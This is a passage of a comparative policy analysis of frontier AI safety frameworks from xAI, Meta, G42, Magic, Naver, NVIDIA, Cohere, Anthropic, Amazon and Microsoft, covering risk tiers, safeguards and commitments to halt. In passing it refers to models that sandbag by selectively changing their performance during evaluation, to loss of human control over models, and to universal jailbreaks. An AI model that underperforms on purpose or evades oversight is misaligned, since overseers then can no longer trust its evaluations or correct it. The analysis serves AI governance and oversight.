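The five elements of analysis are the clearest case of xAI borrowing from the European code. A company first gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, for example from published research or past incidents. It then tests the model, works out how the risk could lead to harm, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and monitors the model after release. Another company might well choose the same steps, but xAI also copied the code's examples, including interviews about the effects on "natural persons", a legal term for people.

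xAI usually uses American spellings, such as "characterize" and "analyzing", but it switches to British ones, such as "modelling" and "analysing", in the passages that match the code.

xAI describes loss of control in the code's terms, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, but it describes harmful manipulation differently. The code refers to the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. xAI refers to people misusing models with "high manipulative capabilities" in ways that could cause large-scale harm. That is closer to Google's version 3.0, which also treats manipulation as a form of misuse, so xAI may have borrowed directly from a leading company here, despite the footnote to the code.

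xAI then does little with the term. It has a subsection on what it does about each of the other three risks, but none on manipulation.

### Tiers without definitions

When xAI decides whether to accept a risk, it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". It says expert red-teaming helps determine "whether the threshold has been reached". But it doesn't define any tiers or thresholds. xAI has removed the limits of 1 in 20 and 1 in 2, the names of the benchmarks, and the list of critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. It now refers only to "a set of benchmarks" or to public and internal benchmarks.

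xAI had a reason to replace its old numbers, because they would not have satisfied the code. The code's tiers measure what a model can do. An answer rate on forbidden questions measures how well the safeguards work, and dishonesty is a tendency, which a company may include in a tier only alongside capabilities. The obvious remedy was to keep measurable limits and base them on capabilities. xAI could, for example, have returned to the benchmarks in its February 2025 draft and tested its models without safeguards.

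xAI may have defined its tiers elsewhere. Companies that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted framework, and they may publish a summary. There can be good reasons to withhold detail about weapons. But the contents page of the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published a month earlier, with the same headings from the code, lists risk tiers for all four domains. Microsoft, which had added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list without thresholds, at least kept its definitions for the other risks.

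xAI writes that frontier models, given suitable tools, can already provide "meaningful uplift" in planning and carrying out cyberattacks. Microsoft would rate a model high risk if it gave such help to a fairly unskilled person attempting a highly disruptive attack, and could not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk. xAI's readers can't tell whether the same ability would put a Grok model in a high tier, a low one or none.

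In other respects the June framework is firmer than earlier versions. METR had found nothing in xAI's earlier framework about halting development, but the new condition for going ahead covers development as well as release and use. xAI also dropped a passage saying that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. In 2025 it claimed protection against a motivated thief without state backing, and it now aims to protect against attackers who work for states as well.

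The promise is therefore stronger, but harder for outsiders to check. Anyone with access to Grok could run MASK and compare the result with xAI's limit. Under the 2026 text, they depend on xAI to tell them what it considers "acceptable".

### METR's template for the code

METR had already published a template showing how a company could fill in the missing parts. It based the first version on its reading of the code's third draft, and offered it in English, French and Chinese. It revised the template in August 2025 to match the final code. METR (2025) updated it again in November, with California's law in mind. The template is in the public domain, so xAI was free to copy any of it.

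The August version gives sample tiers for three of the four risks and lists the safeguards each tier would require. METR warned that these safeguards might not be sufficient.

| Risk | Sample tier | How a company would recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Carries out damaging attacks by itself, at no more than the cost of human experts | Solves half of the challenges that take a typical expert eight hours |
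| Chemical and biological weapons | Helps non-experts towards weapons that could kill more than a hundred people | Performs like models whose developers had already taken precautions against this |
| Loss of control, through AI research | Does substantial research work or speeds up researchers | Completes half of the projects that take experts at least eight hours, or more than doubles researchers' speed |
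| Loss of control, through sabotage | Could undermine a company's security, safety research or oversight | No single measure |
| Harmful manipulation | Left blank | Left blank |

These tiers are closer to the leading companies' thresholds than anything xAI has published. For the weapons tier, METR pointed to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and presumed that a model with similar results on biological tests would reach it. METR's description of the tier likely also draws on Amazon, whose phrase "expert-level, interactive instruction", published six months earlier, is very close to METR's "expert-level, interactive guidance". Wording from a later company may therefore have entered a template for others.

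METR attached safeguards to its tiers at specific points in a model's life. Before developing a model that reaches the weapons tier, the company must have security that meets RAND's third level. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants access to the advanced biological abilities, and confirm that thousands of hours of red-teaming have not produced a universal jailbreak (a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests). xAI lists refusal training, instructions to the model and filters, but does not tie any of them to a tier.

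METR also recommended many of the benchmarks that xAI had used in 2025, including the Virology Capabilities Test, BioLP-bench and Cybench, but warned that there is no clear way to infer a model's capacity for real harm from a benchmark score. In the weapons tier, it therefore described the harm first and used scores as evidence that a model might be able to cause it. xAI had set limits in 2025 without describing the harm, then replaced them in 2026 with descriptions of the risks.

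The two texts also differ on what happens when a risk is unacceptable. In METR's version, the company "will" restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on the market, as in the code. xAI's published framework has no such commitment, although xAI may temporarily shut down a system if leaving it running would make harm materially and unjustifiably more likely.

xAI probably worked from the code itself. METR shortened the code's list of ways to gather information and put it into American English, while xAI kept the longer list and the British spelling. Had xAI started from the template, it would have had to delete the sample tiers or replace them. The code has no sample tiers, only an instruction that each company should define its own.

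## What Meta, NVIDIA, Magic, G42, Naver and Cohere took

The remaining six companies borrowed to very different degrees. Meta kept OpenAI's grades but used them to judge something else. Magic and G42, which both worked with METR, have frameworks whose structure is closest to the earlier ones. NVIDIA and Cohere use "frontier" in their titles but write mainly about ordinary product risk.

### Meta: OpenAI's grades for a different question

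Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025 and tied it to the Seoul commitments. It graded models moderate, high or critical. Meta could release a moderate model but not a high one, and would stop developing a critical one. The grade also determined how closely Meta guarded the weights. After adding safeguards, Meta assessed the "residual risk", which served much the same purpose as OpenAI's post-mitigation score. Meta didn't credit OpenAI, but probably borrowed from it, since both used the same words with the same consequences. Meta had no "low" grade, but this is a minor difference because OpenAI had the same rules for low and medium models.

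OpenAI's grades described what a model could do. Meta started from a catastrophe and worked backwards:

- **Outcome:** known, medium-impact biological or chemical weapons spread to people with low or moderate skill.
- **Threat scenario:** a small group of such people becomes able to carry out complex laboratory work.
- **Enabling capabilities:** the model has graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, for example, and can summarise technical material for non-experts.

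Meta listed six outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three in chemistry and biology. Each had to be plausible, catastrophic, "net new" (not possible with existing tools) and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Google DeepMind, like Meta, had started from paths to harm and worked out which abilities a model would need. In Google DeepMind's framework those abilities are the threshold, while in Meta's they only led to more tests. Suppose a model knows a lot of biology and explains it well to beginners. OpenAI's 2023 framework would have rated it "high" if it gave someone with basic training enough help to create a threat. Meta would also consider whether a group using the model could complete the whole scenario, and could take into account money, restricted materials and access to a laboratory. If the group would still fail, Meta could not rate the model "critical", however much biology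 it knew.

Meta did not want to overstate a model's risk just because the model had a certain ability, and it expected outcomes to stay the same while capabilities changed. The Frontier Model Forum shared part of this concern, warning that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after release. By May 2025 the Forum was describing outcome-based thresholds with "critical, high, medium" as possible levels, so Meta's combination of the two had entered the industry's general advice.

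The weak point in Meta's definition of a critical model was the word "uniquely". A model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which Meta defined as one that would not occur without that particular model. On a literal reading, if another company had released a model that could enable the same scenario, neither model would count as critical. Neither would fit the high grade either, because that grade was for models that gave significant uplift but did not enable any scenario.

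If a model was graded critical, Meta would also re-examine the scenario. If it found other barriers to the catastrophe, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and grade the model again, possibly as high rather than critical. This is reasonable in principle, since each scenario covers only part of the path to the catastrophe, but it let Meta change the criteria after seeing the result.

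### Meta's 2026 successor

A copy of Meta's 2025 text is numbered 1.1, but Meta's change log lists no revision between the first version and April 2026, so any change in 2025 was probably minor. Meta replaced the 2025 text with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 7 April 2026.

| Element | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enables a threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk | The same, or continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario |
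| High | Gives significant uplift but doesn't enable a scenario | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| Lowest grade | Moderate | Moderate or lower |
| Risk areas | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |
| "Net new" | Impossible with existing tools and resources | Impossible with existing tools and resources, leaving out general-purpose AI |

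A model only has to be a material factor to "substantially contribute". This lowers the bar for both upper grades and closes the gap between them. The new baseline is also firmer, because an outcome no longer counts as already possible when a rival's chatbot enables it. Google had made a similar change seven months earlier. But Meta didn't apply the change throughout, and its definition of an uplift study still lets the comparison group use existing AI models.

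Meta's use of "critical" has moved closer to OpenAI's. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required safeguards for High models before deployment and for Critical models during development too. Meta now makes the same division and has softened "stop" to "develop with mitigations". As in 2025, Meta says the grades describe risk before safeguards, yet a model can be graded critical partly because safeguards won't work.

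Two of Meta's new terms also appear to come from OpenAI. Meta will publish a "preparedness report" with each frontier release and a "model spec" describing how its models should behave. OpenAI already used "preparedness" for its framework and "Model Spec" for its own document on model behavior. Meta's reports must include test results, safeguards and the reasons for release, and Meta will test its models against the spec and publish the results.

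For loss of control, Meta now defines its outcomes as losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and to monitor it afterwards, rather than as catastrophes. Meta explains that the eventual harms may be impossible to foresee, but that many paths to them involve these failures. In practice, this means Meta is grading capabilities again. A model goes on to harder tests if, for example, it can consistently do software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, or can selectively change its performance during evaluation. The harder tests include the work of a senior research engineer at Meta.

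In 2025 Meta thought the science of evaluation was too weak to support fixed numerical thresholds, but its new framework has several. In cybersecurity, Meta grades a model moderate or lower if it scores below 75 percent in every category of simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. This is stricter than it sounds, because if all attempts had the same independent chance of success, a model that succeeded only 13 percent of the time would reach 75 percent. If a model reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally grades it high and holds back deployment until it has run more realistic tests.

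The thresholds for safeguards are much looser. In Meta's example, a model passes if it refuses or safely answers at least 80 percent of the questions on BioTIER, a test of biological weapons refusals, and at least 40 percent under a typical set of attacks, so it could answer three in five questions unsafely under attack and still pass. Meta also gives an example minimum of 40 percent on MASK, the honesty benchmark that xAI had used. If that is the share of cases in which the model doesn't lie, it is looser than xAI's already generous limit.

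### G42: two ladders of safeguards

G42 calls its thresholds "Frontier Capability Thresholds" and has set them for biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. It may add others for autonomous operation and advanced manipulation. In 2024, METR used "capability thresholds" as a common name for all three originals. It then helped G42 with its framework, so METR is the most likely source of the term.

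G42's biological threshold, as METR quotes it, covers a model that enables someone with "only introductory biology experience" to develop a weapon. This is close to OpenAI's reference to a student with one introductory course, although G42 could have picked up the phrase through METR. The threshold also covers help with designing new weapons that could do substantially more damage. G42 adds its own passage on biological design tools, specialised models for work such as designing proteins, and acknowledges that there is less research on how to test them. This is a useful addition because most frameworks cover only general-purpose models, although G42 promises little more than to develop measures.

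G42 numbers its safeguards from 1 to 4, which invites a comparison with Anthropic's AI Safety Levels.

| Level | Anthropic, 2023 | G42, deployment | G42, security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe | Basic safeguards | No significant security risk; the weights may be suitable for open release |
| 2 | Models like Claude 2 | Live monitoring, prompt filters, detection of unusual behaviour | Access controls, red-teaming, simulated attacks |
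| 3 | Models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of autonomy | Red-teaming, phased release, adversarial testing | Encryption, access that needs several people's approval, a network that trusts no user by default |
| 4 | Not yet defined | "Maximum safety protocols" | "Maximum security measures" |

G42's levels are numbered similarly to Anthropic's, but they describe only safeguards, whereas Anthropic's number described both a kind of model and the safeguards it required. G42 also gives each model two levels, one for security and one for deployment measures. A model that is hard to misuse through a chat window but dangerous if stolen would need high security and modest deployment measures, a combination that Anthropic's single scale could not express.

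G42's framework resembles Google DeepMind's more than Anthropic's. Google DeepMind had separate sets of levels for security and deployment in May 2024, and Google DeepMind (2025) called the security set "security mitigation levels", the same term G42 uses. G42 could have taken the numbering from Anthropic, but numbered levels are too common to be evidence of that. G42's top level is also nearly as undefined as Anthropic's was. The public summary gives its name, "Maximum Fortress", and little else.

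### Magic: a coding frontier as the trigger

Magic's AGI Readiness Policy is the oldest of the six. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) *Import AI 378* (Clark, July 2024) described it as a series of "if then" commitments, similar in spirit to the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, and reported that METR had advised on it. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is not a neutral observer, but the policy's contents support the comparison.

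Magic listed four "Covered Threat Models": cyberattacks, AI research, autonomous replication and adaptation, and potentially biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI had both covered self-replicating models in 2023, but the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" is METR's. Magic's biological threshold is met if the model can help a non-expert make a pandemic agent or an expert make a new threat. Google DeepMind's two biological levels of May 2024 concerned the same two kinds of user.

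METR quotes Magic's threshold as describing a model that gives "expert-level guidance". That wording probably dates from 2024, which would make it older than the similar phrases in Amazon's framework and METR's 2025 template. METR may therefore not have taken "expert-level" from Amazon. METR advised Magic and gave Amazon feedback, so it may have been the source for both.

It is less clear whether Magic also used "critical capability" before Amazon. The passages on Magic's thresholds that Clark and METR quote refer to "illustrative capability levels that would require strong mitigations". Even if Magic used the phrase before Amazon, that would not show where Amazon found it, because Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels were already public by then.

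Magic devised its own trigger. It promised to have a full set of dangerous capability tests and planned safeguards ready by the time it deployed models that "exceed the current frontier of coding capabilities". It would use public and private benchmarks to tell when its models had reached that point, whereas xAI used benchmark scores to help decide whether safeguards were good enough.

This suits a small company that builds coding models. Coding benchmarks are cheap to run, and a model that can't program well is unlikely to be much use for cyberattacks or AI research. But they are a poor guide to what a model knows about biology, because it can learn about pathogens without beating its rivals at programming. The frontier also moves, so Magic's models could become very capable without ever exceeding it if they improved only as fast as everyone else's. METR's template for companies behind the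 frontier has a similar two-stage design but avoids this problem by using fixed limits.

### Naver: two risks and no thresholds

Naver, a South Korean internet company, borrowed less of the structure. Its AI Safety Framework covers loss of control and misuse (such as making biochemical weapons). This division is closer to xAI's than to Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's. METR found commitments on when to evaluate models and on deployment safeguards, but no capability thresholds. Naver was also the only one of the twelve companies with nothing on protecting model weights. The framework's title nearly matches that of METR's template, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, but the words are too common to prove a connection.

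### NVIDIA: a risk score for every product

Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) explain in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* that NVIDIA was not developing frontier models and was applying its existing risk method to frontier AI risks. The company publishes so many kinds of models that it considers matching particular controls to particular risks infeasible. It also wanted scores that engineers could compare across very different problems, from safety to bias.

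NVIDIA first scores each model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy, and uses the highest of the three scores. Object-recognition software scores low in a shop and higher in a hospital. A frontier model automatically scores 5 because it has a "wide variety of undefined capabilities", and an independent committee must then approve a detailed assessment. NVIDIA can lower the score to 4 by using technical controls to limit the model to uses the company has tested.

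In the detailed assessment, NVIDIA scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

NVIDIA scores a hazard by multiplying its likelihood, its severity and how hard it is to detect or predict, each rated from 1 to 4. Engineers have long ranked faults in cars and machines in much the same way. The method works less well for catastrophes. NVIDIA measures severity by how long a harm lasts and how suddenly it begins, not by how many people it affects. A very unlikely disaster that is permanent, sudden and unpredictable scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, the same as a frequent, intermittent fault with middling scores for everything else (4 × 2 × 2). NVIDIA gives the example of a disinformation risk that falls from 49 to 5 after safeguards, but a score of 49 is impossible on this scale, where the highest score is 64 and the next is 48.

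NVIDIA took its list of frontier hazards from earlier work, citing a 2023 OpenAI document on frontier risk in a footnote. The hazards are cyber offence, CBRN, persuasion, and discrimination at scale. The first three were also categories in OpenAI's first framework. OpenAI's fourth category was autonomy, which NVIDIA replaced with discrimination and used in its 1-to-5 score instead. Simkin and colleagues also cite METR's 2024 digest for the practice of limiting access to the weights of highly capable models. But NVIDIA did not define how capable a model must be in any of the four areas before stronger safeguards apply. It promises to stress-test models against extreme scenarios and lists public benchmarks, some of which it would have to adapt.

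NVIDIA defines a frontier model as one that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a model that only equals the best does not qualify. Meta's 2025 glossary had almost the same wording, although Meta's introduction said "match or exceed". Both companies probably adapted the definition in the Seoul commitments, leaving out "match".

### Cohere: the case against capability thresholds

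Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, knew the leading companies' approach and argued against it. Cohere (2025) objected that studies of dangerous capabilities often lacked clear threat models, and that research on biological risk covered only access to information and did not systematically compare models with the internet. The second complaint was partly out of date, since OpenAI had already compared o1-preview with Google search. Cohere chose to focus on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". For example, it rates discriminatory summaries of job applications high for both likelihood and severity, but considers malware unlikely because its business customers control what their staff do. Its "bright line" for launch is that a new model shows "no significant regressions" from earlier ones in performance or security. That test is sensible for a software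 update, but it can't detect the danger that the leading companies' thresholds address, because a model that became much better at designing pathogens would not count as a regression.

Cohere (2025) presented its framework as part of its industry commitments and as a response to customers' needs, which explains why a document about business software has "frontier" in its title. Cohere and NVIDIA both had reasons to write about the products they sold, but neither framework specifies the level of dangerous ability at which the company would treat a model differently.

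The table shows one borrowing for each company, including the weakest.

| Term taken | Likely source | Strength of the evidence | What was attached to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High" and "critical" (Meta) | OpenAI | Fairly strong: the same words had similar consequences | Rules for release, development and security, based on threat scenarios |
| "Security mitigation levels" (G42) | Google DeepMind | Fairly strong: same term, and a separate ladder for deployment | Four levels of safeguards, the highest barely described |
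| "Autonomous replication and adaptation" (Magic) | METR | Strong: METR's own term, and METR advised Magic | Tests and safeguards due before Magic deployed models beyond the coding frontier |
| List of frontier hazards (NVIDIA) | OpenAI | Strong: NVIDIA cites it | Stress tests and extra oversight, but no capability thresholds |
| "AI Safety Framework" (Naver) | METR's template | Weak: ordinary words | Evaluations and deployment safeguards, but no capability thresholds |
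| "Frontier" (Cohere) | Seoul commitments | Moderate: Cohere refers to industry commitments | A comparison with Cohere's earlier models |

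## If-then commitments: what each company must do when a threshold is crossed

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an if-then commitment by its two ends, a dangerous ability and the safeguards it calls for. To hold a company to such a promise, outsiders also need to know how the company would detect the ability, and what it would do if the safeguards weren't ready. A complete commitment therefore has four parts:

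- a trigger, the ability that calls for action
- a test that shows whether a model has that ability
- the safeguards that the company must then have in place
- a fallback if those safeguards aren't ready, such as a promise to halt

The later companies' fallbacks differ more than their triggers do, and only the fallback can make a company stop.

### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described all four parts most fully. It was the last version before Anthropic removed the duty to pause in 2026, and METR reprints long passages of it.

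Anthropic set two thresholds for CBRN weapons and two for AI research. A model reached the lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use such weapons, and the higher one if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. A model reached the lower AI research threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up the scaling of AI. Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks. It promised to investigate them, but thought that by the time a model became dangerous, the model's value to defenders might make stronger safeguards unnecessary.

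Testing began with a quick check. Anthropic then ran a full assessment if automated tests in risky fields showed progress equivalent to at least four times the effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. It counted these improvements in months because it had no good way to measure them. In the full assessment, staff tested a version of the model without refusal training, since attackers might break the safeguards or steal the weights. Anthropic had to show that realistic attackers could not get enough useful help from the model, so an inconclusive result was not enough to show that the existing safeguards were adequate.

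The safeguards for a model that needed ASL-3 came in two standards.

| What Anthropic had to do | ASL-3 Deployment Standard | ASL-3 Security Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Overall aim | Withstand persistent attempts to misuse the dangerous ability | Be "highly protected" against most attackers who want the weights |
| Study the threats | Map the ways someone could cause a catastrophe with the released model | Map the ways someone could steal the weights |
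| Build defences | Add layers that each catch what the others miss | Follow industry security standards and extend them where necessary |
| Test them | Show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently | Plan audits, including independent checks and attacks by expert testers |
| Keep watch | Fix breaches promptly, and define in advance what evidence would show that the risk is acceptable | Report audit findings to management regularly |
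| Cover partners | Meet the same criteria on other companies' systems | Meet the same criteria on other companies' systems |

Anthropic listed the attackers its security had to withstand, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad methods against many targets. The list excluded states that devised new kinds of attack. Anthropic did not specify most of the security techniques it would use, but it had to produce evidence that they worked.

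If Anthropic couldn't meet a standard at once, it had a sequence of responses:

1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic might block some answers, for example, or use a weaker model for a dangerous subject.
2. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights.
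3. Anthropic would not train any model of equal or greater ability until it had met the security standard. It would compare models with the dangerous one during their initial training and pause if they caught up with it.

The duty to pause training depended only on security. A company can withhold a model that isn't safe to release, but if it can't protect the weights, training an equally capable model gives thieves another one to steal.

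Even this policy left Anthropic some discretion. Anthropic promised to "act promptly" but set no deadline, and two of its own executives judged whether an interim measure was as good as the required one. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* also points out that Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer built an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's share of the added risk would be small.

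### Amazon, Microsoft and Meta in four parts

| Part | Anthropic, before 2026 | Amazon, 2025 | Microsoft, 2026 | Meta, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A described ability in weapons or AI research | A described ability in weapons, cyberattacks or AI research | A high or critical grade | A substantial contribution to a threat scenario |
| Test | A quick check, then a full assessment without safeguards | A maximal capability evaluation of every frontier model | General benchmarks, then a deeper assessment | Tests of enabling abilities, then more realistic tests |
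| Safeguards | The two ASL-3 standards | "Appropriate" measures, with current practices as examples | Enough to reach low or medium, with security that depends on the first grade | Enough to reach moderate or lower |
| Fallback | Interim measures, then withdrawal; no training of equally capable models without ASL-3 security | No deployment | No deployment; a pause in all work if Microsoft can't sufficiently mitigate a risk | No deployment of a high model; no further development of a critical one |

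Amazon clearly describes what happens before a release. The testers report any model over a threshold to the senior vice-president for the team that built it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders approve the safeguards, then review the safeguards evaluation before deciding whether to release the model. If attackers can still reliably get dangerous help from the model, Amazon withholds it until it has better safeguards.

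Amazon has no rule about what its developers may do with a model while withholding it from release. They could train it further or start on a stronger one. This matters little if the only danger is misuse by customers, but thieves can steal a model that Amazon has never released. Amazon does promise extra security measures once a model crosses a threshold, but if those prove too weak, its only stated response is to withhold the model.

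The gap matters most for automated AI research. A company would run a model capable of this research on its own computers to build the next one, so a promise not to release the model would leave the main danger in place. Amazon therefore has a threshold for this danger but no fallback that addresses it.

Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment if it identifies "a risk we cannot sufficiently mitigate", until safeguards have improved enough to meet the risk. This is broader than Anthropic's pause, which covered only training and depended only on security, but Microsoft's condition is harder to trigger. If a model in training became dangerous and the company expected to have adequate security in six months, Anthropic would have had to stop training for those six months, while Microsoft could continue because a risk it expects to control soon is not one that it "cannot" mitigate.

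Microsoft's 2026 text also has a heading that mentions a "safety buffer", but the paragraph under it describes only the second round of testing and the promise to pause. Microsoft does not explain how large the buffer is or how it would use one. The phrase probably comes from the EU code, which requires a safety margin and was part of the reason Microsoft revised the framework.

Meta's fallback is less clear because its 2026 framework describes it in two ways. In 2025, Meta wrote that "we will stop development" if it could not mitigate a critical risk. In the 2026 version of that sentence, Meta promises only to implement the measures in a table, where the entry for a critical model is "Develop with Mitigations". Under that entry, development may proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The text after the table is stricter. In it, Meta promises to continue only once it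 has validated safeguards that bring the model down to moderate or lower.

If the stricter passage governs, Meta must still stop developing a critical model until its safeguards work. The obligation may cover more models than before, because a model can now be critical without being the only one that could enable a catastrophe. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced the new framework, called it "more rigorous". That is fair for the tests and the trigger but doubtful for the fallback, where Meta replaced a plain promise to stop with two conditions that don't match.

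Meta also makes an exception for trials with a limited share of its users. If the model is likely to be more capable in dangerous areas than those Meta has tried before, the company carries out only a preliminary assessment before the trial. If that assessment shows a materially higher risk, Meta must add safeguards before the trial begins. It can delay the full report until the general release, when some of the public may already have used the model.

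### What "appropriate safeguards" consist of

Companies can specify security by naming the attackers it must stop or by listing the security measures they use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mainly took the first approach and tied the required security to particular thresholds. According to METR's summary, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework keeps the RAND levels of version 2.0 and recommends level 2 for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind may still accept a lower level if it judges the security adequate for another reason, for example because it matches what other companies use for similar models.

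For high-risk models, Microsoft also names the attackers its security must stop, which are most cybercrime groups and insiders. Anthropic's list was longer and included some state programmes. For critical models, Microsoft promises its "highest level" of security without naming an attacker. It writes that the requirements "will likely include" tamper-resistant workstations and limits on how fast data can leave the places where it keeps the weights. Such limits help because a large model's weights take up so much space that a thief would need a long time to copy them. These measures are sensible, but "likely" means that Microsoft has not yet committed to them.

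Amazon took the second approach. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found Amazon's account of security the most detailed of the twelve, at nearly three pages. Amazon names the encryption standard for its model data, and requires hardware tokens for access and approval from two people for some sensitive operations. An auditor could check each of these measures but couldn't tell from the framework whether together they would stop a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service or neither.

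Amazon already uses these measures, so they don't show what would change when a model crosses a threshold. Amazon calls them a baseline for the "more advanced security approaches" it is developing for when models reach its thresholds. It evidently doesn't expect its current practices to be enough, but it doesn't describe the more advanced approaches.

Meta's security rule for critical models requires it to protect the weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". "Technically feasible" adds little, because a company can't do what is technically impossible, but "commercially practicable" lets Meta weigh the cost of security. The rule for high-risk models has no such limit, so the exception applies only to the models whose theft would be most dangerous. The 2025 version had the same exception.

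The companies say even less about how safeguards against misuse should grow with a model's abilities. Their lists of safeguards have much in common, including refusal training, filters and monitoring, but *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that Amazon, Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Cohere did not specify which measures applied at which level. It suggests that companies are more specific about security because they can draw on long-established practice in protecting computer systems, but have no equivalent for keeping a released AI model from helping an attacker.

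No company in that study offered proof that its safeguards would be enough for its thresholds. Amazon and Microsoft instead promise to test the model again with the safeguards in place. The quality of this second test matters a great deal because neither company has a fixed list of safeguards to fall back on if the test misses something.

### One model under several frameworks

The table shows what the thresholds for autonomy and AI research would mean for a hypothetical model that can do several days of varied work without help, recover from complicated errors, and complete almost any coding task as well as an expert. The model can't run AI research by itself, because people still have to choose the questions and judge the results.

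| Company | Nearest threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2026 | Several days of general work, or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level | High: further review and safeguards before release |
| Amazon, 2025 | Replaces human researchers and fully automates AI research, development and deployment | Not reached |
| OpenAI, 2025 | As useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Probably high: safeguards before release |
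| Anthropic, before 2026 | Does the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher | Uncertain |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Has already been a cause of substantially faster AI progress | Depends on how Google has used it |
| Meta, 2026 | Consistently does software tasks that take a professional two hours or more | Harder tests |
| G42 | None for autonomy | No action |

Microsoft would rate the model high on either of its two abilities, and could not release it until safeguards had lowered the rating to medium or low. For autonomy, even a medium rating means the model can do only a few hours of work, with human help.

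Microsoft's rule is hard to apply to this model. Customers would want the model because it can work alone for days, and no filter can remove that ability without also removing what they want. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens, by contrast, needn't make a model worse at programming. On a literal reading, Microsoft would have to make the model much less useful before releasing it. It could instead limit the model to trusted customers and argue that the remaining risk is medium, since the framework lets it consider safeguards outside the model and what open-weights models can already do. The framework doesn't settle which reading is right, as it takes its grades from a scheme for measuring risk but defines the grades for autonomy by ability alone.

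Amazon would not face this difficulty, because its AI research threshold would require no new safeguards or delay while people still do part of the research. Amazon would still have to test the model's cyberattack capabilities, and a model that programs at an expert level might well be good at finding and exploiting software flaws. If the model crossed the cyberattack threshold, Amazon would need safeguards against hacking, but these would not address the speed of AI research.

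Anthropic's old threshold is the hardest to apply. An entry-level researcher spends much of the day writing code and running experiments that someone else has planned, and this model could do that. But "fully automate" might also cover deciding what to do when an experiment gives a puzzling result. Anthropic would have had to show that the model was below the threshold, so uncertainty would have been a reason for stronger safeguards. This model is so far below Amazon's threshold that there is little room for the same doubt.

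### Who promises to halt

METR counted nine frameworks with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. The table combines the two counts.

| What the company has conditions for halting | Companies, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Deployment and development | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
| Deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
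| Neither | Cohere |

Some of these entries are now out of date. Anthropic has removed its duty to pause, Meta has softened its wording, and xAI has extended its condition to development. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies change their frameworks, reports a second version for Naver too. It found only one labelled version each for Amazon, G42, Magic, NVIDIA and Cohere, so the entries for those five should still be correct.

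The counts group together very different promises. G42's is among the clearest. It "must" pause further development of the model's abilities if it can't achieve the required level of security, and must restrict deployment if it can't achieve the required deployment safeguards. Anthropic's framework also stops development when security is too weak. But restricting deployment is looser than withholding the model, since G42 could still offer it to some customers.

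G42 states the same aim for security levels 3 and 4. At both levels, the weights must be safe from concerted attempts to steal them with support from state programmes. Although G42 describes level 4 as the maximum, a company that reached level 3 would apparently have reached level 4 too.

Unlike the other companies, Magic has a fallback that can apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. If a model scores above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming ability, and Magic doesn't have a full set of dangerous capability tests ready, it must halt further development until it does. This fixed score supplements another trigger, which moves with the frontier of coding ability. If the tests show that a model has crossed a "red-line", Magic may delay or pause development "in the worst case".

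METR counted nine companies with conditions for halting deployment and did not include Magic. But it quotes Magic as requiring safeguards before wide release if tests show a dangerous ability. That comes close to such a condition, so a less strict reader could have counted ten.

NVIDIA is at the other extreme. METR included it because it mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". NVIDIA doesn't explain when a pause would be necessary, so outsiders know only that it could pause.

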